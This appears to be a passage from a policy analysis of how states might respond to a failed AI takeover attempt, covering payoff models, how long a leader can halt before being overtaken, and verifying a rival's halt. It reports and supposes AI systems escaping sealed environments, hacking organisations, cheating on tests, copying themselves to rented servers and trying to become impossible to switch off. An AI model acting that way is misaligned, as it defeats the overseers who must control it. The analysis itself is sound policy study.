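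How much a failed takeover attempt should raise a government's estimate of the risk of catastrophe depends on how much more likely such an attempt is if continued development leads to catastrophe than if it does not. By the rules of probability, the government would have to think the attempt about three times as likely in the first case to move from 15 to 34 per cent, and about 13 times as likely to reach 70 per cent. A ratio of three seems defensible for an attempt that several laboratories had investigated and agreed on, but 13 is harder to defend, because clumsy attempts by systems that people can still catch might well happen even if development turns out well.

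People who already doubt the danger might change their minds less than this. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cites a study which found that sceptics would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.10 to only 0.25 per cent after a series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage. Evidence of the same strength would take someone who began at 15 per cent to about 31 per cent, just below the level at which the situation becomes a stag hunt. A government's estimate after an incident therefore depends heavily on what its leaders believed before it.

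*Warning shots a theory*, another online essay, expects leaders to react much more strongly. It argues that politicians could wait in most past disasters because their own lives were not clearly at stake. If they realised that AI threatened them personally, they would treat it as seriously as a possible war. The essay's best comparison is with nuclear weapons, because governments understood their destructive power before the first explosion. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete disarmament, but then built thousands of nuclear weapons. Even leaders who fully accept a danger may therefore not stop.

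### Readings that blunt the lesson

Officials could accept every fact about an incident and still conclude that AI in general is no more dangerous than they had thought, because they might blame the company. If its managers ignored warnings or left a server unguarded, the obvious remedy is to punish that company and let more careful ones continue. Blaming one company becomes harder when the same thing happens at another. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic found that several of its Claude models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed environments and hacked into three organisations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*.

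The company might instead announce that it has found and fixed the flaw. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives a reason to doubt such a claim. When a model behaves in ways nobody asked for, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without learning exactly what went wrong. The essay's example is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with users, which was still a problem in August 2025, months after several cases that ended in psychosis or suicide. A government would therefore have reason to ask whether retraining had removed a system's tendency to seek control or only made the system act on it less often.

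A partial fix could be enough to undo a limit. In Gan's payoffs, cutting the believed risk from 50 to 30 per cent turns a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, even though 30 per cent is an enormous risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes a related effect called risk compensation. If states are avoiding the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer can tempt states to use them, which cancels some or all of the safety benefit.

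A third reading is that the defences worked, and officials will want to take the credit. How reassuring this is depends on how the AI was caught. If a monitoring system designed for the purpose caught it within minutes, the incident is some evidence that people can control such systems. If one engineer happened to notice unusual traffic after several weeks, it mostly shows that the country was lucky. *Warning shots for AI existential risk will society answer*, an online analysis of how societies might respond, warns that an incident can even strengthen the case for investing in AI or deploying it, especially if the response focuses on making society more resilient instead of preventing the next attempt.

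The early reaction to the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face suggests that a contained incident can draw a weak response. The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026) observed in August that "barely anyone treated it as a scandal". But the AI agents behind the break-in were trying to cheat on a test. A system that had spent weeks trying to make itself impossible to switch off would be much harder to dismiss as an overeager tool. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues more hopefully that after an incident, campaigners can ask governments to respond to a failure that has already happened, which is easier for governments than acting on a forecast. Pauses that had looked politically impossible might then be open to discussion.

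### Would the rival draw the same lesson?

A rival has less reason to be frightened by a failed takeover abroad. It might distrust the leading state's account of the attempt, and it could easily blame that state's carelessness. It might also be impressed, because an AI system that nearly took over its maker's data centres has shown how powerful such systems can be. Military planners who read the investigators' report could decide to build a system with the same capabilities.

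Precedents from biology suggest that governments respond inconsistently even to accidents at home. China made it a crime to edit the DNA of human embryos for reproduction only after a scientist there had done it. *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi*, from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, treats that sequence as typical of how rules are made. The Soviet Union continued its secret biological weapons programme after anthrax from one of its facilities killed people in the city of Sverdlovsk (more than 100, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues). Frontier AI has more in common with the Soviet programme, which existed to provide a military advantage, than with embryo editing, which offered China no obvious one.

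A state that has copied a leading rival's methods, however, has probably copied some of the rival's problems, so an accident in the rival's programme should worry it more than one in an unrelated programme. Its scientists might see this at once, but whether its government listened would depend partly on how far behind it was and how much it feared the rival. Stafford and colleagues find that a state that is behind holds back from a risky technology, at least until it catches up, if it is not very capable or the two states are only moderately hostile. They find that it is willing to take the risk if it is capable and faces a bitter enemy.

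The two governments will most likely draw different conclusions about the risk from the failed takeover. Suppose the leader now puts the risk from anyone advancing at 80 per cent, and its rival still puts it at 20 per cent. Under Gan's payoffs, the leader then does best by its own beliefs if it stops, and the rival does best by its own if it advances. The leader would keep its limits, but stopping alone is worth only 0.2 more to it than joining the race, so a modest fall in its risk estimate would end them. It would also have a powerful reason to change the rival's mind, because at that level of risk a joint halt is worth 2.5 to it and stopping alone is worth 0. A government with those beliefs might offer large concessions for an agreement or, as Katzke and Futerman fear in a race to superintelligence, consider attacking its rival's data centres.

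## How long a leading state can stop before it is overtaken

A state that stops alone loses its lead only if a rival overtakes it, and how long that takes depends on the kind of lead. A country can lead by having better models, more compute, or wider use of AI in its economy and armed forces. A ban on training stops its models from improving, but its compute can keep growing and its use of AI may not be affected. The best-documented case is the American lead over China.

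### Leads in models, compute and use

Analysts usually measure a lead in AI models by how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's best. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into a single index, on which Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. According to a reply in the forum thread *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 23 October, scored 162 on Epoch's index. An American model first beat that score on 23 April, six months earlier. Jake Sullivan, a former American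 national security adviser, also put the lead at about six months, as reported in The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

How far Chinese models trail the leading ones varies with the skill. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports a British government analysis of 70 tests of narrow cyber skills, in which DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model matched closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. But in July, British and American government testers found the Chinese model Kimi K3 far behind the newest American models at attacking software. It scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

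Differences in test scores can make the lead look much smaller. Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) found gaps from 1.4 to 6.8 per cent, depending on the measure. These percentages don't convert into months, and a few points near the top of a hard test can take a lot of work to gain.

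The lead in compute is larger. Parrack (2026) puts it at about nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, and Dan Wang put it at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November. The lead may also be growing. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Kyle Chan compared the $53 billion that Alibaba plans to invest in AI over three years with the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone.

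China may be ahead in some uses of AI. It installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web's account of the AI Index. JPMorganChase says the United States is betting on the most capable models and China on spreading AI through industry and physical systems. Robot installations are only a rough guide to military use, but a follower that puts slightly older models into its factories and weapons sooner could be ahead in practice before its models catch up.

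### Gan's catch-up model

All the estimates in months are backward-looking. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes them from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. A government considering a halt needs the forward-looking figure, which is much less certain because it is a forecast.

Gan calculates it from the two ways a follower advances. Its own research adds a fixed amount of capability each month, which Gan calls *a*. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, called δ. If the gap is G₀ when the leader halts, diffusion at first contributes δG₀ a month, and the ratio of diffusion to own research is u = δG₀/a. The follower then draws level after

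T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + u) months,

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the gap is 100 points and the follower has been keeping pace six months behind. It must have been gaining 100/6, or about 16.7 points, a month. For the catch-up to take 12 months, u has to be about 3.9. Diffusion was therefore supplying 13.3 of those points, which makes δ 0.133, and the follower's own research was supplying 3.4. After the halt, the formulas give this path:

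| Months since the halt | Gap remaining | Monthly gain from own research | Monthly gain from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 59 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 31 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 12 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

After six months the follower still has almost a third of the distance to cover, because it has less and less left to copy.

The 12 months are an assumption of Gan's model, not a result. The figure comes from *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. It puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from American models and algorithms. Gan calculated how much of China's progress would have to come from this diffusion for both estimates to hold.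 The share is 94 per cent if the lead is four months, 80 per cent if it is six, and 58 per cent if it is eight. Nobody has measured the actual share.

Gan's fuller version, in which research speeds up as compute grows and models improve, shows how much this matters. In each row below the follower starts six months behind:

| Share of follower's progress from diffusion | Speed of its own research, relative to the leader's at the same capability | Catch-up time |
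|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 months |
| None, with compute equal to the leader's | 1.00 | 4.4 months |

A follower with as much compute as the leader needs less than six months to catch up, because it has more chips than the leader had when making the same progress.

Catch-up time also shrinks if both states stop and the follower later resumes. The gap in capability stays the same, but compute keeps growing, which in Gan's model doubles the speed of research every year. A follower that would have needed 12 months to catch up at the start needs 8.6 months after a one-year joint pause and 5.7 months after a two-year pause.

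A leader that is overtaken can regain its lead, because its compute also grows during the halt. In Gan's main scenario, the leader stops for 36 months and loses its lead, but after restarting it is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 3.6 months from the restart, compared with 18 months for the same progress at full speed without a halt. A government that stopped because it feared losing control would therefore regain its lead by rushing through the development it feared.

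### Slowing instead of halting

A leader that slows down can stay ahead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In the 100-point example, that pace is 3.4 points a month, about a fifth of the leader's former pace. The follower cannot overtake the leader through diffusion alone, because diffusion stops when there is nothing left to copy.

If the leader in the example halved its pace, its lead would shrink and settle at about 37 points. If it then stopped completely, the follower would draw level in only 6.8 months. Slowing down therefore leaves the government less time for any later emergency stop.

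In Gan's fuller model, the leader can keep its lead by using only 0.86 per cent of its compute to make models more capable, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. The lower figure is probably too low for the United States. It assumes that China's own research achieves only what the leader could with 1.7 per cent of its compute, although China has about a ninth as much compute as the United States. If Chinese researchers used their compute as well as American researchers do, the minimum under the same formula would be about 5.6 per cent.

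Even so, there would be room for a severe slowdown. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of compute used for capabilities at 15 per cent from January 2027. They estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to prepare something more durable. But a government that slowed down in this way just after surviving a takeover attempt would still be training more capable systems.

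### The case that America can afford it

Parrack's paper, published by the research organisation Forethought in October 2026, makes the most detailed case that the United States can slow its research without being overtaken. Parrack defines slowing as holding frontier AI research below its maximum speed while companies go on using AI widely. Parrack's main claim is that America's real advantage is its compute, which would take China years to match, rather than its few months' lead in models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made a similar argument. It also predicted that Chinese models would match American ones during 2025, but on Epoch's index they did not.

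More compute lets a company run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, but research doesn't speed up in proportion. Parrack estimates that a leading American company with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart would work about 1.9 times as fast. The American company could match its counterpart's pace with a fraction of its chips and use the rest for safety and security. Or it could devote twice as much compute to research as its counterpart and still have plenty left.

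The second part of the argument is that the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China, including military ones, even if the two countries' models were equally good. If China spent half its compute on research, the United States could match that effort and still have about 17 times as much left for other work (8.5 units to China's 0.5, if China starts with 1 and the United States with 9).

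Parrack adds that slowing down might delay progress only a little, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months. This is plausible for a modest slowdown, but the time saved by avoiding such setbacks would hardly make up for a year-long halt.

Parrack also raises the objection that comparing whole countries could be misleading, because China might pool its compute while American companies kept theirs separate. If three companies split the American total equally, each would have three times as much compute as a combined Chinese project, rather than nine times. That is a much less comfortable lead, though the US government could try to pool compute too.

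Parrack's case is for slowing down, and it is much weaker if the government has banned training altogether. Idle chips let a state restart quickly but do not improve its models in the meantime. And the extra AI workers help only if officials still trust AI with military work after a takeover attempt.

Parrack's figures also imply a shorter halt than Gan's. If American companies work 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones, Chinese research runs at about 0.53 of the American pace. That falls between the third and fourth rows of Gan's results and suggests a catch-up time of about seven months. The 12-month figure holds only if the follower depends almost entirely on copying, which is inconsistent with its research running half as fast as the leader's.

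### How the lead could disappear sooner

Theft is the most serious threat to a lead, because a rival that steals a model's weights immediately reaches the leader's level. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can do this, and says that companies are not on course to protect themselves against a state. One reply is that slowing down gives companies time to improve their security. Lifland and colleagues think that slowing research while rushing to improve security could leave the United States with a larger lead at the most dangerous levels of AI.

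That works well for models that do not exist yet, but less well for the model that has just attempted a takeover. Foreign intelligence services would now know that model is powerful, and locking up or deleting its weights would help only if nobody had stolen them before the incident.

Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the output of a better one, is a slower way to catch up. mtslive, in *America First*, judges that Kimi K3 borrows something from American models but that its makers are also very talented. Distillation needs access to the better model, so a halt leaves rivals less to copy, and locking a model away cuts off new answers altogether. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why testers found Kimi K3 so weak at attacking software. Imitators have less chance to learn from the answers that companies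 guard most closely. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months.

Smuggled chips would strengthen China's own research, which does not weaken as the gap closes. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of using smuggled chips and stolen advances to stay one or two years behind instead of four or five. But smuggling would shorten the possible halt by less than this suggests. If it doubled the compute of the Chinese companies in Parrack's comparison, the catch-up time under Gan's formulas would fall from about seven months to between five and six. A government can also keep enforcing export controls during a halt.

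Better algorithms could help China in the same way. According to mtslive, Chinese laboratories have pioneered several techniques that American companies now use. A leading state that stopped could learn from what these laboratories publish. In July, for example, Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights for anyone to download. Gan's model leaves out this learning from rivals, so it may overstate how hard it would be to catch up again. But the leader could not count on it, because a rival that pulled ahead might stop publishing.

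A state that has stopped would find it harder to respond to an abrupt jump in a rival's progress. If AI systems take over AI research, a follower could go from slightly behind to far ahead before the leader had restarted. Gan's scenario includes some of this acceleration: at full speed, the first half of the progress takes 15 months and the second half takes three. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, find evidence for rapid progress towards fully automated research but think its effect on the overall pace is less clear. Automation should favour whoever has more chips, but this helps the leader only if it is using them. A state that relied on its compute to stay ahead would have to notice the jump coming and restart within weeks.

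### If the incident happens elsewhere, or there are several rivals

The takeover attempt might happen in the trailing state instead. In a much milder incident, a Chinese model, Kimi K3, broke out of a British government test environment, an American security firm said in August 2026 (The Straits Times, *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns*, 2026). A trailing state that halts has no lead to use up, and falls another month behind the leader for every month it waits.

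A halt might do only temporary damage to a trailing state that learns mainly by copying. In the 100-point example, a follower that stopped for six months would end up 200 points behind. When it resumed, it would gain more from copying because the gap was larger, and it would recover half of the lost ground in about five months. It would never pass a leader that kept going, but it would not have done so without the halt either. The trailing state may therefore have less to lose by stopping, unless the leader is close to a decisive advantage. However, its halt would do little to reduce the danger abroad if the dangerous model's weights were already public, as Kimi K3's are.

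If a leading state has several rivals, how long it can stop depends on whichever developer would overtake it first. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) makes the same point about companies, saying that those willing to pause together can do so only until the best unwilling company catches up. Every model at the frontier of Epoch's index since 2023 has come from the United States, so for now an American ban would cover all the leading companies at once.

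A third state with enough chips could start from open-weight models, the best of which have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. If China agreed to stop as well, the pause could last only until the next state caught up. That state might need much longer, since it would have far less compute than the leading state or China. But several followers could also learn from one another, so copying would not decline in the way Gan's two-country model assumes.

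### How much time a frightened leader has

A leader that is six months ahead and stops completely probably has between six months and a year before a rival overtakes it. It would have close to a year only if the rival got most of its progress from the leader, and Parrack's estimate of research speed suggests the lower half of the range. The government would have to decide whether to restart before that time ran out, because restarting takes time and officials would not know exactly how close the rival was. If the leader slowed down instead of stopping, it could stay ahead for years.

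These figures depend most on how knowledge reaches the rival. If it leaks out gradually and the leaks then stop, the leader has about a year. If the rival relies on its own research, the leader has about six months, and if the rival steals the weights, the leader may have almost no time. The number of chips matters less during a complete halt but matters a great deal once the leader restarts.

Six months to a year is enough to investigate the incident and improve security, but probably not enough to make advanced AI safe. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. A rival therefore probably could not overtake a state that stopped for a few months, but probably could if the halt lasted until the danger had passed.

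## Whether a state can check that its rival has stopped

A state that halts its AI development may have six months to a year before its rival catches up, but it has to know whether the rival is still advancing. It may easily find evidence that the rival is continuing, since companies sell their models and publish results, but evidence that the rival has stopped is much scarcer. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that checks on public products would miss any model that a state or company kept for its own use.

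Most proposed checks also need the rival's consent. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would let inspectors into each other's data centres. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a long halt to AI development. The government in the hypothetical case has no such treaty. It has its own satellites, spies and trade records, and these reveal only part of what it would need to know:

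| What to check | What outsiders can see | What takes inspectors or other access | What no known method shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips and data centres** | Very large sites; many chip sales | Exact numbers of chips; smaller sites | That no small clusters are hidden |
| **Large training runs** | A site's size and power supply | Whether its chips are training a model or only running one | That many small sites are not secretly training one model together |
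| **What chips are running** | Public AI services | The main work of large, declared sites | That nobody is running a dangerous model on a few chips |
| **Research staff** | Publications, job moves, occasional leaks | What known researchers are working on | That no small team is working in secret |
| **Military sites** | Buildings, power lines, some deliveries | What the chips inside are for | That a closed site contains no AI programme |
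| **Existing weights** | Copies that somebody publishes | Whether known copies stay in a guarded place | That nobody has kept another copy |

### What a state can learn by itself

The largest data centres are hard to hide because of their size and power use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, which are widely used Nvidia AI chips. They are unsure about sites with the equivalent of 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A frontier training run may need 10,000 chips or more, so a rival would struggle to hide one in a single building.

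This advantage will shrink if research continues, because training a model of a given ability takes less computation each year. At the slowest rate Barnett cites, a threefold reduction each year, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 in about two years. At the fastest rate, sixtyfold, the same drop would take about seven months. Developers are also learning to spread a training run across many sites.

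*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking the chips instead of searching for secret buildings. Very few companies can make these chips. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. But sales records do not cover smuggled chips, and China has begun making its own AI chips.

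Researchers are another source of evidence. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret programme unnoticed. This evidence becomes weaker as AI does more of the research. In the hypothetical case, the system already did much of its company's research, so a rival with a similar system might need few people.

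A government working alone could probably tell that its rival still had large data centres, but not what the rival was using them for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects that outside measurements such as power use will rarely be enough to tell training from other work, especially if a state is trying to hide the training. If a rival kept its data centres open to serve customers, they might look much the same whether or not it had stopped training. The premise that the halted state cannot tell whether its rival has stopped therefore holds unless the rival cooperates.

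### What a cooperative rival could prove

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give each country 120 days to declare every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country would have to update its list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The treaty would also ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly fewer than were used to train the strong models of 2025. An undeclared cluster of 16 H100s would need about two years to reach that limit.

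Baker and colleagues break the inspectors' job into four parts. Inspectors must establish that a country's declared computing work is what the country says it is, that this work follows the rules, that its known data centres are doing nothing else, and that it has no hidden ones. The system is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a government that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught.

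They then describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four parts. Three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The other three rely on equipment: security features inside AI chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use.

The layers of verification that rely on people need little preparation. Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. Nobody knows how well methods that rely on people would work against a small, loyal team. Inspectors could also start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

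The equipment exists mostly as designs. Many AI chips already have security features, but Baker and colleagues doubt that these would withstand a determined state. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable technology in 2024. Replacing four million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion. Engineers could attach recording devices to existing chips instead, but precise monitoring might take one device per chip, which would mean making and installing millions. Research funding has been tiny by comparison. One leading approach received $4.1 million in grants in 2024. Barnett wrote in 2026 that monitoring technology still had to get beyond prototypes and demonstrations.

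One of the more promising designs limits how much data can pass between groups of chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange a lot of data, while answering users' questions requires much less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but very slow connections to anything else. These chips could still run a model efficiently, but would be little use for a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips, but not to any code.

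If nothing else works, a country can switch off its chips and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. Scher and colleagues make this the fallback in their treaty. It requires no new technology, but the country would lose all the services those chips provide. A rival that had not suffered a takeover attempt would probably want a great deal in return.

Military sites are harder to check. Barnett warns that states may refuse to let anyone inspect military data centres or classified research, and that this causes distrust even if there is no AI programme inside. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme gives governments some reason to worry about closed sites. The draft treaty allows lighter, more automated checks at sensitive facilities, and up to 20 inspections a year of suspicious sites in each country, with access within 24 hours. But each inspection needs the unanimous approval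 of a council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could treat such a refusal as a sign of cheating. The other country would then have to decide whether suspicion was enough reason to restart its AI programme.

### When the dangerous model already exists

Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. They fall into four groups: governments lose track of chips, limits on training stop working, somebody creates or releases a dangerous model, or political obstacles arise. Barnett rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including the creation of a "catastrophically dangerous" model. The term covers models that could cause a catastrophe themselves and models that could do much of the research needed to build one that could. After a failed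 takeover attempt, somebody has probably already created a catastrophically dangerous model.

Most verification plans assume that no one has yet trained a dangerous AI system. Scher and colleagues write that the world needs to stop before that happens, because governments would otherwise have to control the running of models as well as their training. Their treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored because they are too slow for large training runs. But 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the weights of the leading open models, which take up about 1,000 gigabytes. The treaty could therefore stop a rival from training a new frontier model but not from running an existing one in places that no inspector would visit.

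The methods that Baker and colleagues describe do not reliably solve this problem either. The methods are meant for work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and Baker and colleagues concede that a frontier model might be dangerous even at a smaller scale. They think that security features in chips, or devices that record traffic between chips, might eventually track every copy of a model. That would help only if nobody had taken a copy before the tracking began.

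The leading state would want to know whether its rival had stolen the model before the shutdown. Even if the rival had not, it could not prove this. The rival would have the same doubt about the leading state, which might claim to have deleted the model but secretly keep it for military use. Barnett explains that even tamper-proof training records would not rule out a hidden copy, since somebody could still have extracted the weights from the hardware, and the developer could have done this more easily than any outsider. In the hypothetical case, the system had also copied itself to rented servers, so even its developer might not be certain that every copy was gone.

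A hidden copy of an AI probably matters more for spying and sabotage than for the race between the two states. A few chips could run a capable AI hacker, but to speed up its AI research substantially, the rival would probably have to run very many copies at once. That would take a data centre large enough for intelligence services to find. The leading state could therefore worry less about the copy than about how many chips the rival had available to run it.

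The incident might also make governments more willing to accept inspections. Barnett considers the refusal of international verification reversible, and expects leaders to be more willing if they think inspections are necessary to avoid a catastrophe. Baker and colleagues point out that governments cooperated quickly after the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. But fear could remove only the political obstacle, and a government would still be unable to prove that it had deleted a model.

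### When openness is itself a danger

A rival might refuse inspections even if it were keeping to the limits. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) argue that arms control is rare because, in Gan's summary, the transparency needed to assure compliance can threaten a state's security. An inspector who confirms that a base has no forbidden missiles may also learn what other weapons are there and how to attack them. If convincing a rival requires a state to reveal more than it safely can, the two cannot agree on limits, even ones both would prefer.

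A state loses little by disclosing where its large data centres are, because a competent intelligence service can find them anyway. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a rival could use a list of data centres to choose military targets, but they respond that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and that deterrence and physical protection would reduce the risk.

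However, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues increases this danger. It gathers chips into fewer, declared places, partly so that other countries can disable them if a state breaks the rules. This should discourage cheating, but it also makes the computing power of a state that joins in good faith easier to destroy. A government that already feared an attack on its data centres would find this hard to accept.

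The contents of a data centre are more sensitive than its location. Inspectors who can see exactly what the chips are doing might also see model weights, training methods, customers' data or military work. An inspector who copied the weights would have the model itself, whereas nuclear inspectors can count missiles without learning how to build them.

Baker and colleagues propose using sealed computers. The inspected country would put in its models and code, the inspectors would put in their tests, and only a short verdict would come out. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried an early version with Anthropic. It depends on the same kind of chip security that Baker and colleagues consider too weak to trust against a state.

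*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that states will have to rely on physical access until verification technology improves. Physical access is also what exposes a country most, so openness and security will probably conflict most if a takeover attempt happens soon, before anyone has built and tested better equipment.

States have accepted this risk before. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union, despite their deep distrust, agreed to intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties, which limited long-range nuclear weapons. Similar inspections of AI data centres seem suited to counting chips or confirming that they are switched off, but they are much less suited to establishing what a working military system is doing.

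### How much monitoring would be enough

Monitoring can discourage cheating without catching every cheat. Gan calculates how likely detection must be, using the payoffs described earlier, in which each state gets 2.5 if both stop and 1.0 if both advance, and a state that advances alone gets 3.2. If one state secretly breaks a joint halt and the other finds out in time, the other restarts and both get 1.0, as in a race. Cheating therefore gains a state 0.7 if it goes undetected and loses it 1.5 if it is caught in time. It stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 1.5), or about 32 per cent.

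A state must also detect cheating within the response window, while it can still respond. Gan assumes that findings arrive at random, at an average rate of *m* a month, so the chance of at least one in a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). For this chance to reach 32 per cent, *m* must be at least ξ/*w*, where ξ measures the temptation to cheat and is 0.383 in the example. With a 12-month window, the required rate is 0.032 a month, or about one finding every 31 months.

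Each state must also prefer a monitored halt to a race. A joint halt is worth 1.5 more to each state than a race, but Gan assumes that monitoring at rate *m* reduces each state's payoff by 27 × *m*. Neither will therefore agree to a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 a month. At that rate, monitoring deters cheating only if the response window is at least 6.9 months.

The window shrinks during a joint halt, because the follower's catch-up time does. Gan calls this the agreement's clock:

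| Months since the halt began | Response window in months | Findings needed per month | Value of the halt after paying for monitoring | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

After month 18.9, the halt is worth less to each state than the 1.0 it would get from a race, so neither will keep paying for it. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would hold through month 31.8. By then, so little of the planned 36-month halt would remain that a secret programme could not catch up before the halt ended. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement would never begin. These dates assume a state can restart its research immediately. If restarting took two months, the agreement would end at month 10.9 instead of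 month 18.9.

The dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration, and the monitoring cost leaves out the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe. If a government counted that danger as equal to the cost of the inspections themselves, its total cost would double, and in this example it would refuse from the start. The model also assumes that every finding is true. Real inspectors would get ambiguous results, and a false alarm could end a halt that both sides were keeping.

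A 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter a state that weighs gains and losses as Gan assumes, but a state that cheats anyway, perhaps because it overestimates its chances, still has a 68 per cent chance of success. By Gan's formula, a government that wanted to reduce that chance to 10 per cent would need about six times as many findings, at more than three times the highest price either state would pay. Even if monitoring were funded at the highest price they would pay, about half of all secret advances would succeed at the start of the halt. Halving the cost of monitoring would reduce that share to about a quarter.

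The amount of monitoring needed also depends on how dangerous the rival thinks AI is. A rival that learned little from the takeover attempt might put a race's risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent, instead of the 40 per cent in Gan's example. A race would then be worth 1.6 to the rival instead of 1.0, so it would lose less if it were found out, and the required chance of detection would rise to 44 per cent. The rival would also be willing to pay less for monitoring, because it would gain less from the halt. Under the same formulas, no agreement with this rival would be possible even on the first day. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could last about a year.

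The leading state might instead be too frightened of AI to restart. If it put the risk from anyone advancing at 80 per cent, it would do better to stay stopped even after catching its rival cheating. The rival would then have no reason to fear detection, and better monitoring would make no difference. In Gan's takeoff scenario, the 6.1 months of safety research that make the leader willing to restart also make an agreement possible, but only until month 10.4. But a state too frightened to restart would keep its own limits whatever its inspectors found, so being unable to check on its rival would not cause it to lift them.

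## What happened to earlier arms limits under rivalry

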